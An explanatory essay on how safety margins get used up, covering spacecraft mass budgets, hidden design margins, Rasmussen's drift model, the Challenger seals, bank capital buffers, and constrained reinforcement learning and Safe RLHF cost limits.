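The drug manufacturer's release limit included 3.6 percentage points of strength that the tablets would lose before their expiry date. The manufacturer intended this part of the gap to be used up. Engineers who develop complicated products hold similar reserves, called design margins, and plan how fast to use them up. A structure, by contrast, needs its factor of safety throughout its service life. If people treat a safety margin as a reserve for everyday use, it can shrink for years without anyone noticing. Banks have had the opposite problem, in that they mostly didn't use reserves they were free to draw on in a crisis.

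### Mass and power reserves on a spacecraft

A rocket can lift only so much, and spacecraft nearly always get heavier as engineers work out the details. In *Resource Management and Contingencies in Aerospace Concurrent Engineering*, Karpati, Hyde and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which one part gets heavier because another did. A heavier camera needs a stronger bracket, and the heavier spacecraft then needs more propellant and larger tanks. If each added kilogram requires another half kilogram elsewhere, which requires another quarter, and so on, the first kilogram ends up adding 2 kg in total. If each added kilogram requires another whole one, the growth never stops. A reserve breaks the circle because the other parts are already big enough for a heavier spacecraft.

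NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory manages many of the agency's planetary missions. In its design principles, JPL (2025) uses four quantities to track mass:

- The **basic mass** is the current estimate for the spacecraft without usable propellant.
- The **mass growth allowance** is the growth that engineers expect, given how far they have got with each part.
- The **predicted mass** is the sum of these two.
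- The **allowable mass** is the most that the spacecraft may weigh, which usually depends on the rocket.

The mass margin is what remains after the expected growth, as a percentage of the basic mass:

mass margin = (allowable mass − predicted mass) / basic mass × 100

The table follows an invented spacecraft with an allowable mass of 1,380 kg. Only the last column comes from JPL.

| Milestone | Basic mass | Growth allowance | Predicted mass | Margin | Required margin |
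|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission definition review | 1,000 kg | 150 kg | 1,150 kg | 23% | 23% |
| Preliminary design review | 1,100 kg | 110 kg | 1,210 kg | 15% | 12% |
| Critical design review | 1,240 kg | 60 kg | 1,300 kg | 6.5% | 5% |
| System integration review | 1,320 kg | 20 kg | 1,340 kg | 3.0% | 2% |
| Launch | 1,365 kg | 0 | 1,365 kg | 1.1% | 0% |

The spacecraft gained 365 kg, more than twice the 150 kg that its engineers first expected. With an allowable mass of only 1,150 kg, it would already have been too heavy at the preliminary design review. The required margin falls because fewer things can still change, and it can safely reach zero because engineers can weigh the finished spacecraft. (The company that launches it may also hold back some of the rocket's capacity as a reserve of its own.)

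Each required margin is also a cutoff, and a project can aim for it. At the preliminary design review, the scientists could have asked for another 31 kg of instruments, and the project would still have passed, with its margin reduced from 15 percent to exactly 12. But with the same growth afterwards, its margin at the critical design review would have been only 3.7 percent, where JPL requires 5. JPL warns that meeting its percentages doesn't guarantee enough margin. It also lets a project that misses a required margin continue without a formal waiver if the project has a plan to comply by the next milestone and review boards have examined the plan.

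Goddard Space Flight Center, another NASA centre, reduces its margins on a different schedule. Its *Rules for the Design, Development, Verification, and Operation of Flight Systems* (2025) call for a mass margin above 15 percent in the earliest phases, then 10, 5 and 2 percent, and zero at the end. The power margin starts above 25 percent and never falls below 5, because both the supply of power and the demand for it can still change in flight. Goddard calculates the mass margin as a percentage of the estimated mass, but the power margin as a percentage of the power available. A spacecraft that can generate 1,000 watts and needs 750 therefore has a power margin of 25 percent, whereas dividing by the estimate would give 33 percent. JPL advises people to state the formula whenever they quote a margin.

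Some margins are meant to stay intact throughout development. JPL describes mass and power as resources that a project uses up along a planned "glide slope", but it sets the margin on pointing accuracy once and expects the project to keep it. The flight team may draw on the margin for how many times a mechanism can move before it wears out, but only when something has gone wrong.

### Margins that several teams add separately

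Margins can also compound. The European Space Agency's *Margin philosophy for science assessment studies* (2012) sets minimum mass margins of 5 percent for off-the-shelf items, 10 percent for items that need minor changes, and 20 percent for new items. The agency then adds a system margin of 20 percent to the total. Suppose a spacecraft has 200 kg of off-the-shelf equipment, 50 kg of modified equipment and 100 kg of new equipment. The item margins raise the total from 350 to 385 kg, and the system margin raises it to 462 kg, which is 32 percent more than the original estimate.

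The propellant has to move this larger mass. ESA adds 2 percent for propellant that stays behind in the tanks, and makes the tanks at least 10 percent larger than the propellant requires. The tanks therefore have at least 1.32 × 1.02 × 1.10 = 1.48 times the volume in the original estimate. Each step is reasonable, and ESA keeps them under control by requiring the system margin to be visible and traceable in the mass budget, so an engineer who thinks the tanks are too big can find out why.

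Many companies don't keep such records. In *Design margins in industrial practice* (2020), Eckert, Isaksson and colleagues studied a truck manufacturer between 2013 and 2018. They found that people in different parts of the company added margins under different names and didn't tell each other how much they had added or why. Some added margins to the requirements and others to the product, often for similar reasons, so the company risked paying for the same protection twice.

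Suppose the customer for the steel rod adds 10 percent to the expected load of 100 kN in case the load grows. The sales office, the analyst and the designer then each add 10 percent to the figure they receive, and none of them mentions it. The load in the calculation is now 146 kN. With a factor of safety of 1.5, the rod needs a cross-sectional area of 878 mm² instead of 600 mm².

This rod is heavy but strong, but hidden margins can also make a design less safe, because people who suspect that others have padded their figures tend to cut them. If the sales office and the analyst each remove 10 percent because they assume that the customer has added it, they have removed the same reserve twice. If the customer never added it, there was no reserve to remove. The managers can't tell a generous margin from an inadequate one until somebody writes down what each person has added.

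Eckert, Isaksson and Earl (2019), in *Design margins*, divide a margin into *buffer*, which covers uncertainty, and *excess*, which is the capacity left over. If engineers test a part and find that it is as strong as they hoped, some of its buffer becomes excess, which they can use for something else. At the truck manufacturer, excess let designers reuse existing parts for new requirements without redesigning them. A company that optimizes all the excess away makes one generation of trucks cheaper, but may have to redesign more parts for the next.

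Hidden margins are also common in calculations. Spacecraft engineers at Goddard traditionally keep predicted temperatures at least 5 °C inside the permitted range. The predictions already combine pessimistic assumptions about sunlight, worn surface coatings, power use and the angle of the orbit. If each of four independent assumptions had a 5 percent chance of being true at a given moment, all four would be true together about once in 160,000 moments. Karpati and colleagues compared predictions with flight data from 209 temperature sensors on seven missions. On average, the sensors were 16 °C cooler than the hottest prediction, so most of the real margin was in the assumptions, where few people outside the thermal team would have looked.

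Karpati and colleagues conclude that lower-cost missions could use smaller margins and that the savings could pay for more missions. The 5 °C margin alone adds 0.3 to 0.7 kg of radiator for every 100 watts of heat. Their data support this conclusion for ordinary conditions, although some moving parts ran up to 2 °C hotter than the worst case about 1 percent of the time. The data are weaker evidence of how much margin a mission needs after a serious fault.

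Sometimes nobody remembers what a margin was for. *Margins Leading to Over-Capacity* (Jones, Eckert and Gericke, 2018), a study of a hospital whose new boiler was much too large, concludes that people had probably added margins out of habit, without much thought about whether they applied. Margins like these are easy to cut when money gets tight, and a manager who has seen several pointless ones may reasonably doubt others.

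### How work moves towards the boundary

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, gave the best-known account of how organisations use up margins they should have kept. His paper *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) describes a workplace as a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the company goes bankrupt; beyond the second, the workload is more than people will accept; and beyond the third, the work is no longer safe.

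Within these boundaries, people have a lot of freedom in how they do their jobs, and they try things out. Rasmussen compares their small variations to the random motion of molecules in a gas. But the variations aren't entirely random, because managers push for lower costs and workers look for easier ways to do the same job. Both pressures move work away from the first two boundaries and therefore towards the third. This can happen without anyone deciding to be less safe, as long as people keep the changes that save money or effort.

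A designer who thins a rod to the cutoff can calculate where the cutoff is, but people at work often can't see where safety ends. Rasmussen thinks protective systems make the limit even harder to see. Hazardous plants have several layers of defence, so when one layer fails, nothing visible happens. How far one person can safely go also depends on what people in other departments have done to the other layers.

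Suppose a plant has three independent safeguards, and once a month something happens that each of them should stop. To save effort, the staff skip a little more maintenance every month. Each safeguard fails 1 percent of the time in the first month, 2 percent in the second, and so on. The staff would stop cutting back if they got a warning.

| Safeguards | What counts as a warning | Month by which a warning is more likely than not | How often each safeguard fails by then |
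|---|---|---|---|
| One | An accident | 12 | 12% |
| Three | An accident, when all three fail | 41 | 41% |
| Three | Any single failure | 7 | 7% |

Having three safeguards delays the accident by more than two years. But if the staff notice only accidents, they get no warning before the first one, and by then each safeguard fails 41 percent of the time. If they instead record each time any one safeguard fails, they will probably get a warning within seven months, when the chance that all three fail together is still about one in 3,000.

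Rasmussen's main example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving with its bow doors open. The accident killed 193 people. His diagram of the causes includes equipment that had made the ship heavier, too many passengers, overloaded trucks, a berth that didn't suit the ship, and pressure to leave quickly. Different people made the decisions behind these conditions at different times, each trying to do their own job cheaply. Rasmussen argues that preventing the last mistake would only have postponed the accident, because some other ordinary variation would eventually have set it off.

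### Rasmussen's remedies

If normal work is moved further from the boundary, Rasmussen expects people to adapt and use up the extra distance, as when drivers with better brakes drive faster. A change meant to improve safety could even make things worse if it leaves people less room to recover once they have lost control.

Safety campaigns push against the pressures to cut costs and effort. Rasmussen thinks they work only while they continue, because those pressures never stop.

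Rasmussen thinks the most promising approach is to find the boundaries, make them visible to the people doing the work, and let those people practise near them. He suggests that working close to a known boundary may be safer than requiring a very large margin, which is likely to erode unpredictably under pressure. He disagrees here with engineers who rely on factors of safety. But his approach requires someone to know where the boundary is, and he admits that for loosely organised work, how to find it was still a research problem. Where nobody can find the boundary, a margin may be the only protection available.

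For nuclear plants and similar systems, he recommends that staff check the assumptions of the risk analysis during operation. If the analysis assumed that a pump fails once in a thousand starts, the plant should count the failures. This is the third row of the table above.

### Drift into failure, and the evidence for it

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot, developed the idea further in *Drift into Failure* (2011). He emphasises that each step is small and looks acceptable compared with the last. He also argues that regulators and safety departments can take part in the drift by approving the steps.

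One of his cases is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed off California in 2000 and killed all 88 people on board. A long screw in the tail that controlled the aircraft's pitch had failed because the threads of its nut had worn away. US investigators blamed insufficient lubrication. In 1987 the airline greased the screw every 500 flight hours. By 1996, after several extensions, it did so every eight months, or about every 2,550 flight hours. Aircraft kept flying safely after each extension, which seemed to show that the next one would be safe too.

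Most of the evidence for drift comes from studies of past accidents. Rasmussen relies on accident records and on court reports about disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl. These can show in detail how a margin disappeared, but not how often drift leads to an accident, because nobody investigates the firms that drifted without having one. Rasmussen observes that workers almost never follow rules exactly, so investigators can always find someone who broke one. If nine in ten firms cut corners and it did no harm, investigators would still find cut corners before nine in ten accidents.

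In *Modeling Rasmussen's dynamic modeling problem* (2022), Morrison and Wears turned Rasmussen's account of drift into a mathematical model of an organisation under pressure. A model like this can show that the pressures Rasmussen describes are enough to cause drift, but not that they caused a particular accident.

A 1994 study by Aschenbrenner and Biehl gives a more direct test of one part of the theory, the claim that people use up added margins. It followed a Munich taxi company in which some cars had anti-lock brakes and otherwise similar cars did not. The cars with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as the others, and their drivers braked harder and drove less carefully. The study had a control group and recorded events as they happened, so it avoids hindsight bias. But individual drivers feel the difference in the brakes at once, so the result may not apply to a company whose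 margin erodes over ten years.

### The Challenger seals

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. Each of these joints had two rubber seals, called O-rings, each about 7 mm thick. The second was there in case the first failed.

The seals were designed so that the gas would not damage the rings. Engineers first found erosion after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, and found it again on several later flights. After a flight in January 1985, the deepest erosion was about one third of a ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had not failed until engineers cut it one full radius deep, so NASA officials said the seals had a safety factor of three.

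The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated the accident, objected to this in an appendix to its report, writing that "erosion was a clue that something was wrong." He compared the rings to a bridge. If a beam cracks one third of the way through under the bridge's expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, rather than a safety factor of three, because the design has already failed.

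The "factor of three" compared the damage that would destroy a ring with the damage seen so far, rather than comparing strength with expected load, and nobody understood the damage well enough to know how much worse it could get. NASA had a formula for predicting it, but Feynman noted that some of the measurements behind the formula were twice as high as the fitted curve. Erosion of two thirds of the radius was therefore plausible even if nothing else changed. He also pointed out that gas had sometimes blown past partly eroded rings, so a ring could fail to seal long before erosion cut through it.

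The temperature did change, and cold rubber springs back more slowly. On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting until the joints were at least 53 °F (12 °C), the temperature on the coldest earlier flight, the one in January 1985. Their managers overruled them, and the air was 36 °F (2 °C) when *Challenger* took off. The commission later found heat damage to rings after every earlier launch below 61 °F, but after only four of the 21 warmer ones.

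The second ring provided less protection than people assumed. In 1982, NASA stopped counting it as a reliable backup because the joint could open slightly under pressure. In April 1985, gas burned through the first ring in another kind of booster joint and damaged the second. NASA then formally restricted launches, but the manager responsible waived the restriction for every flight that followed.

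In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that managers mostly followed the rules. She had expected to find, as many people had concluded, that they knowingly took a reckless risk to keep to the schedule. Each time the rings came back damaged, engineers analysed the damage and explained at formal reviews why it was acceptable. The accepted damage then became the standard for judging the next flight. Vaughan calls this the *normalization of deviance*. She agrees that pressure to launch mattered, but thinks it worked mainly by shaping what people regarded as normal.

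If Vaughan is right, stricter obedience to procedures would not have saved *Challenger*, because the procedures allowed people to move the cutoff. At first the cutoff allowed no erosion of the O-ring, then some, and eventually any amount that left enough of the ring. Feynman also observed that NASA gradually changed its criteria so that flights could go ahead on time. The two accounts differ mostly over whether people should have known better, since Feynman thought the error in reasoning was plain, while Vaughan explains why the people who made it didn't see it.

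This case is better evidence of drift than most because NASA documents from before the accident record each step. But it can't show how many other anomalies NASA accepted without harm. A second shuttle, *Columbia*, was lost in 2003 after insulating foam hit its wing. The investigation board found that NASA had come to treat foam strikes as routine in much the same way.

### Bank reserves that became a new cutoff

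Forbidding people to use a margin preserves it, but also prevents it from helping in an emergency. The economist Charles Goodhart illustrated this with a story about a traveller who arrives at a railway station late at night and finds one taxi. The driver refuses to take him, because a local rule requires that there always be a taxi at the station.

International rules try to avoid this by giving banks a minimum and a usable reserve above it. A bank's core capital, mostly money from its shareholders, must be at least 4.5 percent of its assets after weighting them by risk. On top of that, every bank should have a "conservation buffer" of another 2.5 percent, which brings the total to 7. A bank may drop below 7 percent in bad times, but must then keep more of its profits instead of paying them out as dividends and bonuses:

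| Core capital | Share of profits the bank must keep |
|---|---|
| Above 7% | No requirement |
| 6.375 to 7% | 40% |
| 5.75 to 6.375% | 60% |
| 5.125 to 5.75% | 80% |
| 4.5 to 5.125% | 100% |

Suppose a bank has 1,000 million euros of risk-weighted assets and 72 million of core capital, or 7.2 percent. It then loses 5 million, and its capital falls to 6.7 percent. It can use the buffer, go on lending and retain 40 percent of its profits. If it instead wants to return to 7 percent without new capital, it must shrink its assets to 957 million, which means making or renewing fewer loans. If many banks do this at once, they make a crisis worse, and the buffer exists partly to prevent that.

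The 2020 pandemic was the first big test of these buffers. Regulators in many countries publicly encouraged banks to use them, but hardly any did. In *Early lessons from the Covid-19 pandemic on the Basel reforms* (2021), the Basel Committee, which writes the international rules, reported that most banks stayed well above their requirements. This proves little by itself, because governments guaranteed loans and supported borrowers. As a result, banks lost much less than they had feared, and many did not need the buffer.

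Comparisons between banks are more informative. Couaillier and colleagues, in *Caution: do not cross!* (2022), used records of individual euro-area loans and found that banks with little capital above their buffers lent less than other banks to similar firms. Some of the firms that got less credit couldn't replace it, and they cut jobs. In the United States, Berrospide, Gupta and Seay (2021) found that banks close to the buffer reduced their loan commitments to small and medium-sized firms by about 1.4 percent more per quarter than other banks. In both places, banks close to the buffer behaved as though the top of it were the minimum.

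They had reasons to, since shareholders dislike losing dividends and the first bank to go below 7 percent may look weaker than its competitors. Banks also didn't know how soon regulators would expect them to refill the buffer. Another reason resembles the problem at the truck manufacturer. The European Systemic Risk Board pointed out in 2021 that the same capital often counts towards both the buffer and a separate minimum, such as the one that limits total borrowing. A bank that uses up this capital as a buffer may fall below the other minimum, so part of the buffer was never available.

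Regulators can get around this by lowering the requirement themselves. The rules include a second, "countercyclical" buffer, which authorities raise in good times and can cut to zero in a crisis. In March 2020, the Bank of England cut it from 1 percent to zero, so banks could use that capital without falling below the requirement. But regulators can only release a buffer they have already built up, and many euro area countries had set theirs at or near zero before the pandemic. In 2022, the Basel Committee supported authorities that choose to keep this buffer above zero even in normal times.

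## Learning agents trained under a cost limit

Rasmussen's workers moved towards the boundary of safe work because they kept any small change that saved money or effort. Software that learns by trial and error improves in much the same way, and a single training run can include millions of steps. To make such software safe, researchers usually set a limit on its average amount of unsafe behaviour. Training then tends to bring the average up to that limit.

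### Rewards, costs and the limit

In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an agent acts in a real or simulated environment and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. Its *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Training changes the policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely.

Mathematicians describe the environment as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, and the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. A *constrained* Markov decision process adds a second number, the cost, which is positive when the agent does something unsafe, and a cost limit *d*. If *J*<sub>r</sub>(π) is the average total reward in an episode under policy π, and *J*<sub>c</sub>(π) is the average total cost, the problem is to

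maximize *J*<sub>r</sub>(π) subject to *J*<sub>c</sub>(π) ≤ *d*.

An episode is one run from start to finish, such as one drive across a room. (Many methods give later rewards and costs less weight than earlier ones, which doesn't matter here.)

Much of the research uses Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that OpenAI researchers published in 2019, or its successor, Safety-Gymnasium (2023). In a typical task, a small robot earns reward for reaching a goal and incurs a cost for entering marked hazards on the way. In Safety-Gymnasium, the usual limit is an average cost of 25 per episode. If the shortest route to the goal crosses a hazard, the robot can earn more reward by incurring more cost, so the best policy within the limit has an average cost of exactly 25.

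### How the penalty weight finds the limit

The most common way to solve the problem is the Lagrangian method, which repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy for a number of episodes and measure its average cost.
2. Raise the penalty weight λ if the average cost is above *d*, and lower it if the cost is below *d*, but never below zero.
3. Change the policy a little to increase reward minus λ times cost.

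The weight λ is the multiplier, or shadow price, of the cost limit, but the program has to learn it. If the average cost stays below *d*, the weight falls, the penalty for unsafe behaviour shrinks, and the policy takes more risks. If the average cost stays above *d*, the weight rises and the policy takes fewer risks. Training can settle only where the average cost equals *d*, or where the weight has fallen to zero and the policy is still within the limit. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) therefore treats the cost limit as a setpoint, like the temperature on a thermostat.

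Training may also never converge. Suppose each round of training would raise the average cost by 10 without a penalty, and each unit of penalty weight lowers it by 10. The limit is 25, and the weight rises by 0.1 for every unit of cost above the limit and falls by 0.1 for every unit below it.

| Round | Average cost | Penalty weight after the round |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 35 | 1 |
| 1 | 35 | 2 |
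| 2 | 25 | 2 |
| 3 | 15 | 1 |
| 4 | 15 | 0 |
| 5 | 25 | 0 |
| 6 | 35 | 1 |

After six rounds, the cost and the weight return to their starting values, and the cycle repeats forever. The cost averages exactly 25 over the cycle but is above the limit in a third of the rounds. In round 2 the cost is already back at the limit, but it keeps falling because the weight, which has added up all the earlier excess, is at its highest. Stooke and colleagues explain that this kind of overshoot is inherent in the method.

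The remedy comes from the controllers that engineers use in factories. It adds one penalty that depends on how far the cost is above the limit now, and another that depends on how fast the cost is rising. In the example, adding 0.05 to the weight for each unit the cost is currently above the limit, and subtracting 0.05 for each unit below it, changes the costs to 30, 22.5, 21.3, 24.4, 26.6 and 26.1, after which they settle at 25. This removes the oscillation, but the policy still ends with no slack.

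### What an average at the limit allows

A policy can meet a limit of 25 on average cost even if most of its episodes exceed 25. If 25 of every 26 episodes have a cost of 26 and the other has a cost of zero, the average is exactly 25, but 96 percent of episodes are above the limit. The average is also 25 if three quarters of episodes have a cost of zero and the rest have a cost of 100. In this second case, fewer episodes exceed the limit, but they exceed it by much more.

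Since costs can't be negative, an average of 25 limits how many episodes can have high costs. At most a quarter can cost 100 or more, and at most a tenth can cost 250 or more. A tighter bound requires a different kind of limit, such as a chance constraint on the share of episodes above 25.

*Saute RL* (2022) reports how costs vary between episodes in a task where a simulated car drives to a goal. With a Lagrangian method, the average cost during training was 16.65, but the worst tenth of episodes cost 51 or more and the worst hundredth cost 64 or more. The paper's own method includes the remaining safety budget in the state the agent sees, so the agent can become more careful when little is left. This reduced the average cost to 0.22, and at least 99 percent of episodes had no cost. The average reward fell slightly, from 2.91 to 2.81. The method has done less well in some later tests, as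 described below.

### Safety Gym agents with a limit of zero

For some hazards, such as a robot hitting a person, the only acceptable number of occurrences is zero. Setting *d* to zero seems to solve the problem of averages. Costs can't be negative, so an average of zero means that no episode has any cost.

*AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) tested this in Safety Gym with two well-known methods. PPO-Lagrangian combines the penalty weight with a standard training algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) at each step makes the small change that gives the most reward within the cost limit. If no small change would meet the limit, it only reduces cost. Under both methods, the average cost fell to 0.5 when that was the limit, but it did not reach zero when the limit was zero, even after training had settled.

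He and colleagues then set the limit below zero, which no policy can meet. CPO came close to zero violations with a limit of −0.1 and reached zero with a limit of −1.0, but it lost much of its reward. This is expected, because CPO is always over a negative limit and never gets to the step that pursues reward.

The negative limits made no difference to PPO-Lagrangian. The limit doesn't appear in the third step of the Lagrangian method, where the policy changes. It affects only how fast the weight rises, and the weight already can't fall when the limit is zero.

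A stricter cutoff therefore doesn't always produce a safer result. The rod's designer could calculate the thickness that a stricter cutoff required, but a learning agent has to discover safer behaviour from the costs it incurs. In Safety Gym, the agent incurs no cost until it is inside a hazard, so the better it avoids hazards, the fewer examples it has to learn from.

He and colleagues had more success when they changed the cost itself. When they also charged the robot for every step that took it closer to a hazard, PPO-Lagrangian came close to zero violations with a satisfactory reward. CPO reached zero but again lost reward. They then ran an automated search for a better additional cost, starting from 50 random candidates and repeatedly altering the best ones. With the cost it found, both methods reached zero violations in every task they tried, with rewards similar to before. This approach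 resembles the penalty on closeness to the cutoff in the rod example.

### Benchmark results from 2025 and 2026

Later work has confirmed that a limit of zero is hard to meet. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, tested ten existing methods with a limit of zero on seven tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, using the hardest version of the navigation tasks. Their own method requires each update to achieve 75 percent of the largest cost reduction that a small change could bring, and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward. These are some of the results for a robot that must reach a goal among hazards:

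| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Episodes with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| SB-TRPO (the new method) | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 79% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |
| C-TRPO | −2.5 | 8.7 | 88% |

(The reward is negative when the robot moves away from the goal. TRPO-Lagrangian and C-TRPO are variants of the two methods that He and colleagues tested.)

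No method was close to perfectly safe on this task, and those with the fewest violations hardly did the task at all. Average cost is also a poor guide to single episodes. The methods in the second and third rows have almost the same average cost, but one breaks the rules in 32 percent of episodes, with an average cost of about 56 in those episodes, and the other in 21 percent, with an average of about 81. On easier tasks the new method did much better, with no violations in 98 to 100 percent of episodes.

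Wagner and colleagues also raised the limit for the existing methods from zero to 15. On the easier tasks, the methods used up the allowance and became much less safe, but earned little more reward. A developer therefore can't assume that an agent will leave an allowance unused just because using it earns little extra reward.

Where the limit is above zero, average costs in some recent results are very close to it. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports results for HASARD, a newer benchmark in which the agent sees its surroundings through a camera. It has six tasks at three levels of difficulty, with cost limits of 5 or 50. The version of PPO-Lagrangian with the controller from Stooke and colleagues ended within 5 percent of the limit in 16 of the 18 cases and well below it in the other two. Overall, it was slightly above the limit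 in nine cases and below it in nine, so it failed half the time, as the rod with no slack did. Plain PPO-Lagrangian was above the limit in 15 cases. The method that shows the agent its remaining budget was above the limit in 11, sometimes by a factor of more than three.

Agents don't always end so close to the limit. On five simulated robots that must move fast without breaking a speed limit, Yu and colleagues found that plain PPO-Lagrangian ended with average costs between 13 and 28 when the limit was 25. But the average cost was often above the limit during training, including in 39 and 42 percent of updates for two of the robots. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, also report frequent violations with both the plain method and the one with a controller. Their own controller reduced violations by up to 74 percent.

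Yu and colleagues propose a method that starts to penalize costs before the average reaches the limit. If every episode had the same cost, the penalty would begin at half the limit. For the same two robots, this reduced the share of updates above the limit to 7 and 13 percent. On HASARD, the method met the limit in all 18 cases, and in each case it earned more reward than any other method that did so. In one task with a limit of 50, it had an average cost of only 13 and more than twice the reward of the method with the controller. The other method can't have been at the best point the limit allowed, so some of the apparent conflict between reward and safety came from poor training. (Yu and colleagues took the competing HASARD results from archived runs instead of repeating them.)

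The size of the gap depends on how much reward the agent can gain by being unsafe. With the settings that Yu and colleagues used, a limit of 25 and equal costs in every episode, training would settle at an average cost of

(25 + 10λ) / 2.

This is 17.5 if a weight of 1 is enough to discourage further risk, 25 if the weight must be 2.5, and 27.5 if it must be 3. As with the rod's logarithmic penalty, the gap shrinks when performance matters more, but here it can disappear.

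Another approach uses a separate filter between the agent and its environment to replace unsafe actions before they happen. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that such filters can greatly reduce or eliminate violations during training on Safety-Gymnasium without reducing reward. But the filter has to distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones, and Wagner and colleagues point out that such methods typically need an accurate model of the environment.

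### Tightening the limit to cover estimation error

The agent's average cost is only an estimate, so one remedy is to subtract a guard band ε from the limit *d* and train against *d* − ε. If the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 30, an average over 100 episodes has a standard deviation of 3. For a 5 percent risk that a given policy breaks the limit of 25, ε must be 1.64 × 3 = 4.9, so the average in training may be at most 20.1. With 10,000 episodes, ε falls to 0.5. A program that compares many policies on the same data needs a larger ε because of the optimizer's curse.

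Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) prove in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* that a careful version of this idea works for environments with a limited number of states and actions. Their program counts how often it has tried each action in each state. It raises each estimated cost by an amount that shrinks as the square root of this count grows, so rarely tried actions look more dangerous than they probably are. It also raises each estimated reward, so those actions look more attractive too. In every episode, it follows the policy with the highest optimistic reward estimate among those whose pessimistic cost estimate is within the limit.

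This works only if the program already knows a strictly safe policy, one whose average cost is below the limit. At the start the program has tried nothing, so every pessimistic cost is high and no policy passes. It therefore collects its first data by following the known policy, until that policy's pessimistic cost falls below the midpoint between its actual cost and the limit.

Under these conditions, Liu and colleagues prove that, with a probability as close to 1 as the user likes, the program follows a policy within the limit in every episode. Its *regret*, the total reward it misses compared with the best policy that meets the limit, grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. After 100 times as many episodes, it has missed about ten times as much reward in total, so the average missed per episode is about a tenth as large.

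How long this takes depends on the known policy's slack. With a limit of 25 and a known policy that costs 15, the program must reduce the added amount to 5 before it may try another policy. If the known policy costs 20, the added amount must fall to 2.5, which takes about four times as many observations. A known policy with no slack would be useless, because the program could never reduce the added amount enough to try another.

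If the program doesn't know a safe policy, Liu and colleagues can't rule out violations. They instead tighten the limit during training, by an amount that shrinks with each episode, and prove that the total violation stays below a fixed bound however long training continues. They still assume that a strictly safe policy exists and that the program knows that policy's cost. In their total, episodes below the limit offset episodes above it.

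Agarwal, Bai and Aggarwal (2021), in *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Constraint Violations*, use a similar shrinking margin for tasks that never end. After *t* steps, the margin is proportional to √(ln *t* / *t*), so it shrinks to about an eighth of its size between step 10,000 and step 1,000,000. They explain that if the margin shrinks too fast, the agent will break the limit, and if it shrinks too slowly, the agent will miss too much reward. They also note that an agent with "zero violations", as they use the term, may still break the limit early in training.

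All these theorems concern average cost, so a policy whose average never exceeds the limit can still have single episodes far above it. The margin also doesn't cover hazards that the costs leave out, or changes in the environment after training. By then the margin may be close to zero, because the method shrinks it as the estimates improve.

### Language models with a limit on harm

Developers can use the same method to make language models less harmful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and the developer trains the language model to produce replies that the second model scores highly. That single score has to combine helpfulness and harmlessness. Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, instead uses one model to score how helpful a reply is (the reward) and another to score how harmful it is (the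 cost). The developer then maximizes average reward while keeping average cost at or below zero.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a safety margin and a separate test. During training, they require

average cost + *K* × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ,

where τ is the limit, zero or lower, and *K* depends on the number of prompts and on the accepted risk of returning an unsafe model. They deliberately make *K* larger than the usual statistical formula would, because training evaluates many versions of the model on the same data.

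The method then tests the trained model on held-back prompts, which is like retesting the rod. It returns the model only if the upper end of a confidence interval for the model's average cost is within the limit. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer might keep the old model.

Suppose the accepted risk is 10 percent, the test uses 4,000 prompts, each training update uses 64, and the cost has a standard deviation of 5. (The last two figures are invented.) With the settings Chittepu and colleagues recommend, *K* is 0.69, so the average cost in training must be −3.4 or lower. The final test only requires an average of about −0.1 or lower. A model that meets the training constraint should therefore pass the test easily, unless it does much worse on the new prompts.

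Chittepu and colleagues prove that the method returns an unsafe model no more often than the accepted risk allows, provided the average cost in the test is normally distributed, which is nearly true for large samples. In 30 trials with a small model and an accepted risk of 10 percent, the method never returned an unsafe model. If the true failure rate were 10 percent, the chance of 30 trials without a failure would be about 4 percent, so this is fair evidence that the rate is lower. But every trained model passed the test, so the trials don't show how well the test detects unsafe models.

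They also compared their method with Safe RLHF at five limits, with one trial of each. Both methods met the limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only the new method met −9 and −12. GPT-4 then compared the two resulting models' replies to 100 new prompts. It judged the new method's reply less harmful in 46 cases and more harmful in 29, and more helpful in 55 cases and less helpful in 30. The stricter constraint therefore didn't make the model less helpful in this comparison.

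The limit still applies to an average, and the costs here can be negative, so harmless replies can offset harmful ones. Suppose 95 percent of a model's replies have a cost of −2 and the other 5 percent have a cost of 30. The average is −0.4. This model would pass the final test, but it would fail the training constraint in the example because its costs vary so much. The training constraint therefore gives some protection that the test doesn't against rare, very harmful replies.

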